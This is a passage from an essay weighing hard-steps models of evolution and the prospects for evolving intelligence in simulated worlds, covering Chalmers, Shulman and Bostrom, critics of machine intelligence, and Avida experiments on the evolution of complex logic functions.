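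But the model does rule out hundreds of hard steps. This helps answer the luck objection, because it excludes a history in which evolution was lucky at nearly every stage. If there were only a few hard steps, evolution did everything between them without extraordinary luck. An engineer who could get past those few steps by design would face a much easier problem than the total odds suggest.

Even fewer hard steps fit if the model includes a fixed delay after a step or lets some steps happen in any order. Catastrophes have the opposite effect. If an asteroid can wipe out the only organisms that have completed a step, success requires completing the later steps before the next disaster. Successful planets will therefore tend to have passed through those steps quickly, and Carter's model will underestimate how many hard steps there were. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk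 can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend the model to include catastrophes and evolutionary dead ends that undo earlier steps. Shulman and Bostrom think the effect is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, since a longer history also gives more opportunities for hard steps.

The model also misses luck that a planet gets only one chance at. For example, nervous systems might evolve quickly, but the first design might not scale up and might crowd out better ones. Even if only one planet in a million avoided this dead end, the successful planets would show no long delay to indicate that anything unlikely had happened.

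### Since the split from chimpanzees

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago. On the hard-steps model, if n hard steps occur within a habitable period of length T, the average gap between them is T/(n+1), which is 1.1 billion years for four steps and 0.7 billion for seven. Two hard steps within 6 million years would therefore be very unlikely, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that there has been at most one since the split.

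A hard step is still possible, but its likelihood depends on when it could first have happened. If it required an ape much like our common ancestor with chimpanzees, it had to wait for one to evolve and then took no more than 6 million years. With seven hard steps, the chance that a particular one would be so quick is about 7 × 6 million / 5.5 billion, or 0.8 percent. With four, it is 0.4 percent. A hard step of this kind is therefore very unlikely under the model.

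But if many animals had been capable of taking the step for hundreds of millions of years, and our ancestors happened to be the ones who did, the wait would have been long even though the step was recent. The recent date would also be expected if this was the last hard step, because a civilization should appear soon after it. The model therefore can't rule out that the change from clever animals to humans took extraordinary luck. It counts only against luck that depended on something special about the apes of 6 million years ago.

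### How strong is the case for rarity?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put Carter's argument in Bayesian form. They estimate how long each of up to four transitions would usually take, rather than how many hard steps there were. The four are the origin of life, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. They start by assuming that the average wait for each is between 10^-14 and 10^10 billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. They then update on the dates in the fossil record and correct for the fact that we could only be on a planet where every transition happened in time.

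Before the update, the four-transition model gives an 18 percent probability that the waits are short enough for intelligence to have more than a 1 percent chance of evolving during Earth's lifetime. After the update, this probability falls to 0.03 percent, and the model gives about an 89 percent probability that the waits are so long that the chance is below 1 in 10^24. The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars.

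The dates rule out very short waits. If complex cells usually took a million years to evolve, they should have appeared much earlier than they did. But the dates can't rule out very long waits, because we would expect the same record whether the typical wait was long or absurdly long. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge, the weight given to absurdly long waits depends only on the initial assumptions. The 89 percent figure therefore depends heavily on allowing waits of up to 10^10 billion years. With three transitions and a maximum of about 40 billion years, there would be a 10 percent probability that intelligence had better than a 10 percent chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that maximum unrealistically low. It probably is too low for the origin of life, but the fossil record doesn't show this, and someone who knew more about how each transition happened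 could reasonably choose a different range.

They also accept that SIA would reverse their result. Under SSA, the dates support at most the conclusion that intelligence usually takes more time to evolve than a planet like ours has. The dates don't favor odds of one in 10^1000 over odds of one in a thousand, and enough re-runs could overcome odds of one in a thousand.

The model makes a testable prediction about red dwarf stars, which can last about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as the Earth's habitable period. If their planets were as suitable for life as ours, two hard steps would be 200², or 40,000, times as likely to be completed there, and four steps more than a billion times. Almost all civilizations would then orbit red dwarfs, but ours does not. The model therefore predicts that something makes those planets at least 10,000 times less hospitable. If astronomers found that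 they were well suited to complex life, the hard-steps model would become much less plausible.

*A Lonely Universe*, a response published in *Inference*, compares the paper's method to giving crows puzzles and judging each one's difficulty by how long they take to solve it. Applying the results to other planets assumes that those planets have crows. Similarly, life elsewhere might never face the transitions that our ancestors went through. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if much easier routes to intelligence existed, we should expect to have arrived by one of them.

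This dispute matters less for the evolutionary argument than for the search for aliens. Re-running evolution from something like the early Earth would keep the conditions in which crows evolved, so the estimates apply if they are right. If someone builds intelligence another way, the evidence from crows no longer applies, and the difficulty of our own evolutionary route may be irrelevant.

### Did evolution have to wait for the Earth?

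Mills and colleagues, who are Earth scientists and astronomers, dispute Carter's premise that nothing delayed evolution. The Earth's surface changed enormously, and each evolutionary step may have had to wait until conditions allowed it. Mills and colleagues think Carter treated the Earth as unchanging, so that evolution could have finished at any time.

Oxygen is their main example. The atmosphere had almost none until the Great Oxidation Event, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. They infer from the highest permanent settlements that people need at least 53 to 59 percent of the present level. The atmosphere reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago, so it has been fit for humans for about 9 percent of the Earth's history. Open fires need about 88 percent of the present level. On this view, humans came late because the air was unbreathable for most of the Earth's earlier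 history, and hard steps aren't needed to explain the timing.

Researchers usually look for hard steps among events that happened only once. Mills and colleagues also question whether five popular candidates were really unique: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. An event can look unique without being improbable. Later cases might have died out without leaving a trace, or the first lineage might have prevented others from following it, as the first living things may have done by using up the available resources.

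A modern amoeba shows how easily a repeated evolutionary innovation could go unnoticed. Biologists long thought that complex cells had gained photosynthesis by capturing bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that *Paulinella chromatophora* had done something similar between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, no paleontologist would have recognized them as a second case.

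The even spacing of the five candidates is not good evidence for the hard-steps model, though it has made the model more attractive. The model predicts that the gaps between steps are equal on average, not that they are equal in any one history. If five hard steps were placed at random in 5.5 billion years, the longest gap would average about 2.2 billion years and the shortest about 0.15 billion. The gaps between the candidates are more even than that. They average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. This evenness may partly reflect how people chose the list.

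Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. This made short waits more plausible, but over 60 percent of the probability remained on waits so long that intelligence had less than one chance in 10^12 of evolving. They concluded that oxygen wasn't enough to overturn their result. This is weaker evidence against Mills and colleagues than it seems, because a good part of the 60 percent comes from the starting assumptions. In the ordinary two-transition model, about a third of the probability was on such long odds before they added any dates.

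A better objection is that an alternative has to explain all the delays, including the long wait for complex cells. Mills and colleagues propose a separate environmental window for each step, but the evidence is uneven and is strongest for humans. Animals' oxygen requirement is so uncertain that the atmosphere may have met it hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis may have been delayed because the oceans were too hot, but many climate modelers think they were mild. The rise of oxygen also has to have been likely, because if it was a fluke, the hard steps have only moved from biology to geology. Mills and colleagues argue that it was bound to happen eventually once photosynthesis had evolved, though they don't claim to have refuted Carter's model.

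They weaken Carter's inference a great deal, though they don't refute it. He preferred hard steps partly because he could think of no reason for a delay, and now there is a plausible one. The delay also suggests fewer hard steps in our recent past. If humanlike intelligence could evolve only in the last 400 million years, and a billion years remain, we arrived 400 million years into a window of 1.4 billion. The chance of arriving that early is 29 percent with one hard step in the window, 8 percent with two and 2 percent with three.

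If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen took much of evolution's 4 billion years to build up in the atmosphere. Someone trying to evolve intelligence on a computer could skip that delay, because simulated animals need oxygen only if the programmer decides they do.

### Which steps an AI designer would have to repeat

Most of the popular candidates for hard steps are things a designer of intelligent machines doesn't need. This greatly weakens the support Carter's argument gives to the luck objection, even if his model is correct.

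| Step | Evidence that it happened more than once | Would a designer need to solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | None that survives | No, since computers can already copy programs |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | None that survives | No, since computers run on electricity |
| Complex cells | Disputed fossils at most | No |
| Sexual reproduction | None considered here | No, since a programmer can write code that mixes two parents |
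| Multicellular bodies | Many cases, though perhaps only one like animals | No |
| First nervous systems | None, according to Shulman and Bostrom | Perhaps, if neuron models leave out something essential |
| A brain design that can be extended to human level | Unknown | Yes, or an equivalent |
| Learning, memory and tool use | Octopuses, crows, elephants and others | Yes |
| Human language and abstract thought | Disputed, perhaps in extinct relatives | Yes |

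If all the hard steps are in the first five rows, a literal re-run of evolution from the first cells would fail, but nobody has a good reason to start there. Learning, memory and tool use do matter to a designer, and they are the abilities for which convergence gives the best evidence against luck.

That leaves nervous systems, their capacity to be extended, and the final change to human intelligence. We can learn little about the first two from the timing evidence if a planet gets only one try at them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe how the last could have involved extreme luck. If language needed a particular combination of N genetic variants, each with two forms and none useful alone, the chance of getting it would be about 2^-N. For 100 variants, that is about one in 10^30. Some linguists think that language arose suddenly and depends on "merge", the ability to combine two items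 into a set and then combine that set with something else. Others think that natural selection improved language gradually, as it improved the eye, in which case language didn't need such luck.

Even the sudden version would not show that language is hard to design. A programmer needs only a few lines of code to combine two items into a set, however many lucky mutations it took for a brain to be able to do the same.

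## Whether a simulated environment could stand in for nature

An engineer who evolves minds on a computer can leave out cells and oxygen, but the creatures still need a world to live in. Chalmers answers the complexity objection by saying that artificial evolution could take a quite different route to intelligence. This assumes that people can build a world that does nature's job well enough. The reasoning behind this assumption has three steps:

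- (a) Selection changes a population only through inherited differences in fitness, meaning differences in how many offspring its members leave.
- (b) A designed world can supply the differences in fitness that favor intelligence.
- (c) Therefore selection in a designed world can produce intelligence, and the rest of nature's detail is dispensable.

Shulman and Bostrom don't put it in this form, but their defense of simple environments relies on something like this substitution argument.

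### What selection needs from a world

Premise (a) is close to a definition of selection. If each variant averages as many offspring in one world as in another, selection favors the same variants in both. Suppose foxes on an island catch nine out of ten slow rabbits, and a line of code in a simulation deletes nine out of ten slow rabbits. If nothing else differs, speed spreads equally fast in both populations.

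But this has to hold for every variant that might arise, including those the programmer never imagined. A slow rabbit that digs a burrow would escape a real fox, but it dies in the simulation because the code checks only its speed. The code can replace the fox only until a rabbit does something new, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to produce inventive creatures.

An environment affects how brains develop and learn as well as which animals reproduce, and selection can favor an ability only once it has appeared. A child who grew up in an empty room would do badly on most intelligence tests, whatever their genes. Premise (b) is therefore too weak, because the designed world has to give creatures the experience they need to become intelligent as well as reward them for it.

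### Worlds that reward reasoning

Natural selection often favors intelligence only weakly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that in a very deadly environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from a greater ability to learn. The designer of a simulation could make life safer and longer, and could reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving rather than the very fast instincts or excellent eyesight that nature often favors.

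AI programs already work in highly abstract settings, such as worlds of mathematical symbols and simple game tournaments, and both have an advantage for evolving intelligence. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so programmers can reward mathematical ability greater than their own. In a tournament, the opponents improve along with the player, so the test gets harder without anyone writing a new one.

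Shulman and Bostrom also cite the AI researcher Shane Legg, who in 2008 discussed fitness functions made of pure intelligence tests that rise smoothly in difficulty. Smoothness matters because of premise (a). If a thousand creatures all score zero on a calculus exam, selection has no differences to act on. If the exam starts with questions that a few of them can answer, those few leave more offspring, and the next questions can be slightly harder. The designer has to find a series of questions that leads to general intelligence, with each step requiring only a small improvement.

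Creatures may also pass the tests without becoming intelligent. Suppose they must open a box to get food, and the box always opens the same way. A creature born with the right reflex opens it immediately and gets all the available food. A creature that has to work out the mechanism spends a third of its time experimenting and gets 67 percent, so selection favors the reflex. If there are instead 20 kinds of box and each creature meets one at random, a creature with a single reflex gets 5 percent on average, while one that experiments still gets 67 percent.

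These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a simple world needs variety more than realism. Even then, a creature might inherit all 20 reflexes, so the designer would need more kinds of box than a brain of any practical size could store reflexes for. And a creature that could open any box might be good at nothing else. Premise (b) is plausible for particular reasoning abilities but much less certain for general intelligence, because a designer who rewards one family of problems may get a specialist in that family.

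The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a related complaint after hearing Chalmers lecture on simulated evolution. He said Chalmers had blurred the distinctions between natural and artificial selection and between physical and virtual evolution. He didn't elaborate, but the first distinction matters. A breeder who selects dogs for their looks gets good-looking dogs that may be unhealthy. Similarly, an experimenter who selects programs for their test scores gets high scores that may not come from intelligence. So selection by test score might not produce intelligence, even though natural selection did.

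This is a good reason for caution about premise (b), but it does not mean that the idea of simulated evolution is confused. Inherited differences in reproduction change a population whether a breeder or a hard winter causes them. A programmer can also let creatures reproduce whenever they have gathered enough simulated food, without a judge. Selection would then work much as it does in nature, though the programmer would lose the advantage of selecting directly for intelligence.

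Pigliucci also asked what it would mean for a virtual intelligence to exist. One might worry that simulated intelligence is no more real than simulated rain, which doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers avoids this problem by defining intelligence, for his argument, in terms of behavior, and behavior as the physical outputs a system produces. On this definition, simulated intelligence can be real intelligence, just as a simulated creature's proof of a theorem is a real proof once somebody prints it out.

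### Minds outside the physics

A simulation that included the physics of every brain would need enormous computing power. Chalmers suggests giving the virtual world a relatively simple physics and running the creatures' minds separately. One kind of process calculates what happens to bodies and objects, while another calculates what each creature thinks. At each moment, the physics process sends each mind its sensory information, receives commands for its body, and calculates the result. Many virtual worlds already work this way, and it means the minds don't have to be built out of simulated atoms.

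The creatures would find this arrangement puzzling, since they would presumably find no brains if they opened one another's heads. Chalmers expects them to adopt some form of Cartesian dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical body. They would be largely right about their own world, because nothing physical in it does their thinking.

The drawback is that the creatures could not easily study or improve their own minds. They might build computers inside their world and create AI on those, but the computers would be part of the simulated physics, so their speed and capacity would depend on the machine running the simulation. Chalmers concludes that the creatures would need some special way to monitor and reprogram their own mental processes. This is a problem if the AI inside the simulation is meant to develop into AI+ and then AI++, but not if the goal is only for human-level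 intelligence to evolve, since our ancestors became intelligent without knowing what neurons were.

For evolution, the connection between body and mind is a more serious difficulty. A natural brain is part of the physical world, so it uses energy and any part of it can change. In Chalmers's design, a larger mind needs no extra resources unless the programmer requires them, perhaps as simulated food. That could help, since the demands of large brains have held back intelligence in nature. But the programmer also decides what information reaches the mind. If the physics includes vibrations in the air but the code passes the minds information only about light, no creature can evolve hearing.

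### Bodies, culture and values

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen was one of the commentators on Chalmers's paper who denied that intelligence is only information processing. He worried that AI would leave out embodiment. If thinking depends on having a body and dealing continually with rich surroundings, a mind that evolved by answering puzzles would lack something essential. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn raised a similar concern about culture.

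Chalmers replies that engineers can build these things into an AI. They could put it in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate a physical and cultural environment around it. He admits that simulating the environment too may take more resources than simulating a brain alone, but thinks his arguments otherwise still hold.

Chalmers answers Heylighen by putting back some of nature's detail. This is a good answer to someone who thinks AI has to be a mind in isolation, but it conflicts with the substitution argument, in which Shulman and Bostrom leave out most of that detail. If intelligence needs a rich body in a rich world, a simulation can't save computation by using a simple world, and evolving robots in the real world would be extremely slow.

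Culture may be easier to simulate than bodies, because much of what makes social life demanding comes from other minds, which an evolving population already contains. A designer could let creatures watch, copy, teach and deceive one another without simulating a realistic forest. But the creatures would have to develop their culture from nothing, and the designer would have to let them live long enough to pass it on.

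*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It argues that an intelligent system needs grounding, which is roughly the connection between its internal symbols and the things they stand for, but could have this in a digital environment without a body in the physical world. Some object that digital worlds carry too little information to simulate reality, but the paper argues that this limit is practical, not theoretical. It also argues that intelligence doesn't require intuition about physical objects, because a system can pursue goals in a world that has none.

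However, the paper concedes that AI will probably arise first in embodied form, because creating a consistent simulated environment is so complicated. It also assumes that computing power and energy are abundant. The paper therefore supports the claim that a simulated world could work in principle, but gives little reason to expect one soon.

Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off, because values require a rich environment. Chalmers replies that AI in a rich environment would not have this problem. Evolution may also produce something like values in a fairly poor environment. If creatures die without food, those that do nothing to get it leave no descendants, and the survivors will act as though food matters to them. It is harder to say whether anything really matters to such creatures.

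### Modeling complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, reject both AI by design and AI by simulated evolution. They define an agent as an artefact that acts in an open environment based on what it senses there. They conclude that people cannot engineer an intelligent agent of this kind or create a situation in which one would emerge by itself, a possibility they associate with Chalmers. They don't expect machines to reach even the intelligence of a bee.

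Their reasons come from thermodynamics and mathematics. The University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* summarizes a later book in which they compare human-level machine intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. They argue that mathematics limits what anyone can model, and that human intelligence lies beyond that limit. Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) reconstructs one of their arguments as starting from the premise that, for some complex systems, no model can make predictions reliable enough for the purpose at hand. Complex systems keep changing, so a model that fits a system's past may not fit its future.

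If this premise is true, it would be a serious problem for emulating a particular brain. It matters less for simulated evolution, because evolution produced brains without a model of them, and a designer who sets up variation and selection doesn't need one either. The simulated world also doesn't have to predict what happens in ours. A weather simulation cannot predict the storms of a particular day next year, but it can produce realistic storms, and a creature that had to survive them would face much the same difficulties as in real ones.

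Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a programmed world is too orderly to prepare a creature for an open one. The program is a perfect model of its world, and nature has no such model. But having a perfect model doesn't make a world easy to predict. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, who are skeptical of machine intelligence, acknowledge in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. A creature inside such a program could not work out its future in advance and would have to cope with surprises, as animals do.

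*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), one of several other replies from a symposium on Landgrebe and Smith's book, argues that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one, and that a perfect model of the mind may be unnecessary. The point about perfection is less effective against Simon's version, which requires only reliable predictions. But that version also gives Landgrebe and Smith more to prove. They have to show that a model good enough for intelligent behavior is impossible, even though people behave intelligently while making many bad predictions.

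*What Is a Machine?* objects that their argument assumes a particular kind of AI, a model trained on data to produce an algorithm for a digital computer. Simulated evolution need not begin with data about human behavior, but it still produces an algorithm for a digital computer. If no such algorithm can be intelligent, an evolved one can't be either. *Back to Evolutionary Intelligence* (2024) proposes hybrid evolving systems as a way forward, but this is a research direction and not yet evidence that the difficulty can be solved.

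### Uses that nobody can list

Roli and colleagues have a more specific objection to artificial worlds. They think general intelligence requires the ability to find new affordances, which they define as the opportunities and obstacles an environment presents to an agent with goals. A step, for example, affords climbing. People find new affordances when they improvise a repair from whatever is lying around.

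Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and that one use doesn't follow logically from another. An engine block powers a car, but it can also be the frame of a tractor or a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Knowing that it works as a paperweight doesn't tell anyone that it can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues also argue that an algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and relations that its program already defines, explicitly or implicitly, and that it can combine these in vast numbers of ways but never discover a truly new object, property or relation.

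They compare a program's world to a set of LEGO bricks. The bricks fit together in a huge number of ways, but their shape determines all of them. A child with tape and a knife can join the bricks in other ways and cut them into new pieces, so nobody can say in advance what will count as a brick. Jaeger (2023) later described the same contrast as one between small worlds, where every problem is well defined, and the large world where organisms live.

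One reply is that a programmer can write down physical properties and general rules, and let the uses follow from them, rather than list each use. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly. A simulated feather with only a number for warmth could never help a creature fly, but it could if the simulation calculated how air pushes on surfaces, even if the programmer never thought of flight.

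Roli and colleagues partly anticipate this. They agree that a program could discover how to crack a coconut with an engine block if it were given the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They say this would not be discovering a new affordance, because the possibility was already present in what the programmer wrote. But by this standard, it is unclear that people discover new affordances either, since the properties of iron and coconut shell meant that engine blocks could crack coconuts before anyone thought of it. If an affordance counts as new when it is new to whoever discovers it, then simulated creatures can discover new ones too.

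They also apply their objection to robots, imagining one that needs to open a coconut and has only an engine block. It might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no way to determine that this information was useful and that moving to the left was not. Each step toward the solution would happen by luck, with no sign of progress until the coconut broke.

A robot operates in the real world, with real coconuts. So if the objection works against robots, the problem cannot be a lack of detail in the environment, and adding detail to a simulation would not help. The objection is really to algorithmic minds in any environment. It also has trouble explaining natural evolution, in which mutations occur regardless of whether they will be useful. Roli and colleagues say that selection can preserve a useful new action once an organism has hit on it. Selection in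 a simulation can do the same, and a designer can add rewards for intermediate steps.

They answer that organisms have goals and algorithms don't. An organism continually rebuilds the parts that keep it alive, and this self-maintenance gives it needs, so things can be good or bad for it. Nothing matters to a program, they argue, so it has no reason to notice one property of an engine block over another. They also say that AI systems lack actions that come from the history of their own internal organization. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a LessWrong discussion, replies that "historicity of internal organization" seems to mean memory, and that language models have plenty of memory in the billions of numbers they acquire in training. This rebuts the sentence the commenter quotes but not the rest of the theory, because storing the effects of the past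 is different from keeping oneself alive.

A simulated creature could, however, be made to spend food on rebuilding a decaying body, including the parts that gather food. Roli and colleagues would not count this as real self-maintenance because it would still be an algorithm. Yet they report that other researchers have modeled the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's abstract diagram of self-maintenance in an ordinary programming style. They maintain only that no model can capture everything an organism might do. They say one can always extend a model to include a behavior it missed, but never finish it. An engineer who wants human-level problem-solving doesn't need a finished model, because no person finds every use of an engine block either.

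### A stick in three worlds

Suppose a hungry creature sees fruit beyond its reach and a stick nearby. In the first simulated world, the programmer has written a rule that a stick extends a creature's reach. Selection can produce creatures that reliably use the stick to get the fruit, but the stick has no other use. Roli and colleagues are right about a world like this, where nothing would happen if a creature tried to hold a door open with the stick.

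In the second world, the code contains no list of uses. The stick has a length, a weight and a stiffness, and general rules determine how solid objects push one another. Creatures can use the stick to rake in fruit, lift a stone or bridge a gap. If they can also join objects end to end, ten kinds of object make 100,000 different chains of five. Roli and colleagues would call this mere combination, but it is enough to produce tools that surprise the programmer.

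Nothing bends in the second world, however. Betty the crow made a hook from a straight wire, but no creature there could do the same, no matter how long selection continued. So the programmer builds a third world with materials that bend and break. Creatures can now make hooks, but they can't harden a stick in a fire until the programmer adds fire, and there will always be something else to add.

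The two sides disagree about what would happen if a creature from the second world moved to the third and found a wire. If its ancestors evolved only a collection of habits with sticks, it would fail. But if they had to deal with many unfamiliar objects, selection may have favored a general tendency to handle new things, see what they do and remember it. Such a creature could find out that wires bend, though nothing in its ancestors' world did. Defenders of the substitution argument think selection could produce creatures like this, while Roli and colleagues think no algorithm could make the discovery.

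This makes the dispute partly testable. A success would be strong evidence against the claim that programs can't discover properties their programmers left out of their ancestors' world, though a failure would prove little, since the second world might have been too uniform. Roli and colleagues could reply that the discovery was implicit in the creature's learning procedure, which is how they answer the objection that neural networks find unexpected patterns in data. But if they count every success as implicit in the program, their claim no longer rules out any behavior by a machine. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing by observation, but Chalmers defines intelligence as behavior, and by that definition a perfect imitation is intelligent.

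### No possible simulation, or no known one

Landgrebe and Smith claim that no simulated world could produce intelligence, which is a stronger claim than that nobody knows which simulated world would. Roli and colleagues claim the same of any simulation that runs on an ordinary computer. Jaeger is slightly more cautious in a later paper, calling human-like general intelligence "extremely unlikely" within current algorithmic methods.

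Chalmers holds that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as we like. If so, a simulation that tracked every atom on the early Earth would give evolution at least the same chance of producing intelligent behavior as it had here. Someone who still claims that no simulated environment could stand in for nature has to say either that living things depend on processes no computer can imitate, or that the simulated creatures would behave intelligently without being intelligent. Roli and colleagues take the first position, saying that a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any algorithm, could not do everything an organism does. Their evidence is mainly the argument about affordances, which does not establish such a broad claim.

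Another commentator on Chalmers's paper, Selmer Bringsjord, also claimed that human minds exceed what Turing machines can do. Chalmers saw little reason to believe it, but added that if natural systems do use noncomputational processes, engineers might use them too. AI could then still be possible, but simulated evolution might not produce it, because a simulation on an ordinary computer would lack those processes. Roli and colleagues suggest that machines made from living cells might escape the limits they describe.

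Simulating Earth atom by atom would take far too much computing power, so that option doesn't help an engineer choose an environment. A simulation somewhere between that copy and a grid of puzzles may be detailed enough to produce intelligence and simple enough to run, but nobody knows how detailed it would have to be. Shulman and Bostrom are probably right that the best environment for evolving intelligence would not be the closest copy of nature. But the range of simpler worlds is enormous, and most of them may produce clever specialists or nothing interesting.

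Because of this uncertainty, a re-run would take more computation, and the increase depends on how well the designers can guess which worlds would work. If one in a thousand of their candidates would work, trying them at random would add only about three orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimates. This holds only if some of the candidates are good enough and the designers run each one for long enough. If the most intelligent creatures in a simulation had stayed at the level of fish for a very long time, its designers would not know whether to change the world or keep waiting.

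## What artificial evolution has produced so far

Chalmers cited the early accomplishments of artificial evolution as a reason to think that people can evolve intelligence by their own route. Programmers have been running evolution in simulated worlds for more than thirty years without producing anything close to general intelligence. But some of their experiments test parts of the substitution argument, especially its claim that a designed world can supply the differences in fitness that lead to complex abilities.

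### Tierra and Avida

Around 1990, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a world inside a computer's memory whose creatures were short programs that copied themselves. Copying was imperfect, so mutants kept appearing, and programs that copied themselves faster filled more of the memory. Ray wrote no fitness function, and he didn't design the parasites that evolved. These were programs that lacked their own copying instructions and used their neighbors'.

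*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* greatly exaggerates when it cites Tierra and its successor Avida as confirmation that evolution has "the same creative force" on computers as in living things. The parasites had evolved an ingenious way to get copied, but nothing in Tierra rewarded a program for doing anything else. In the article *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Christoph Adami more modestly calls Tierra a "proof of concept" that computer programs can evolve.

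Adami developed Avida to experiment on evolving programs as Lenski did on bacteria. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) describes an early version in which the programs live on a grid and interact only with those nearby. Adami and Brown found that this layout made the population more diverse and better at adapting. Avida can also reward programs for performing logical operations, so selection can favor abilities other than fast copying.

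### How programs evolved a complex function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used these rewards to study how a complex ability evolves. Each organism in Avida is a loop of instructions that runs on its own simulated processor. There are 26 possible instructions, and only one, *nand*, does any logic. It takes two strings of 32 binary digits and writes a 0 wherever both have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. An organism can perform other logic functions by combining several *nand* instructions with instructions that read, move and output the strings.

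The hardest function in the experiment was EQU, short for "equals", which writes a 1 wherever the two strings have the same digit. It takes at least five *nand* operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

An organism needs processing time to run its instructions, including the ones that copy its genome. It receives an amount proportional to the length of its genome, multiplied by a bonus for each logic function it performs. The bonus doubles with each additional *nand* that the function requires:

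| Functions | Fewest *nand* operations | Processing time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

An organism that performs all nine functions therefore gets about 34 million (2^25) times as much processing time as one with an equally long genome that performs none. An organism gets no extra time for repeating a function, and no bonus if even one digit of the output is wrong.

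Every population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written organism that could copy itself but performed no logic operations. Its genome had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each copy introduced an average of 0.225 new mutations, and each newborn replaced a neighbor or its own parent, so the population stayed the same size. The runs lasted almost 16,000 generations, measured by the original organism's reproduction time. By the end, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU.

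Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 populations in a world that rewarded only EQU, and none of them evolved it. These populations produced more genomes than the earlier ones, an average of 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be shorter and they reproduced faster. But an organism that was halfway to EQU gained nothing, so selection did not preserve the parts. The failures show that the simpler rewards made a large difference, though not that EQU can't evolve without them, since a chance of 5 percent per population would still produce 50 failures in a row about 8 percent of the time.

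EQU could evolve even when some of the simpler functions earned no bonus. In 36 other worlds, the researchers removed the bonus for one or two of these functions and ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every world, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34 percent, compared with 46 percent when every function earned a bonus). A designer could therefore fail to reward a couple of useful intermediate functions and still get the result, though less often, at least for a function like this one.

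The populations also reached EQU by very different and roundabout routes. Sixteen mutations to the original organism could have been enough, but the actual lines of descent included between 51 and 721 steps at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. In the population studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the function. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35, so EQU had evolved largely from parts that were already useful.

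One mutation on that route destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on it in that genome. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Removing every organism that did worse than its parent would have blocked those routes, just as keeping only the fittest of Lenski's early bacteria would have discarded the eventual winners.

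Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions, and reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. This is a good defense of Darwin's theory, but it doesn't fully help someone who wants to evolve intelligence. The programmers knew that EQU could be built from *nand* operations, so they could easily choose simpler functions that led toward it and set the bonuses to match. Nobody knows the equivalent functions for general intelligence. EQU is also very far from intelligence, since it only compares two strings digit by digit.

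### How much a population's past matters

In *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (2021), Bundy, Ofria and Lenski used Avida to run a larger version of the experiment that moved bacteria from glucose to maltose. They let ten populations evolve from one ancestor for about 66,000 generations in a world that rewarded 38 logic functions. From each population they took the most common organism at an early, an intermediate and a late point. Each of these 30 organisms founded ten new populations in each of two new worlds, for 600 populations in all. One world rewarded the 38 old functions and 38 new ones, and the other rewarded only the new ones.

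This design separates the effects of chance, history and adaptation. Populations with the same founder live in identical conditions, so any differences between them are due to chance. If the descendants of one founder consistently do better than those of another, the difference is due to history. If populations generally do better than their founders, the improvement is due to adaptation.

When the founders came from the early point, adaptation affected fitness more than chance or history in both worlds. When they came from the late point, history affected fitness at least as much as adaptation in the world where the old functions still earned rewards. In the world where only new functions earned rewards, adaptation's effect overtook history's within a few thousand updates, Avida's unit of time, even though the founders' ancestors had spent 500,000 updates in the old world. Wagenaar and Adami,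 in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, also found that history mattered more when the old and new environments were similar.

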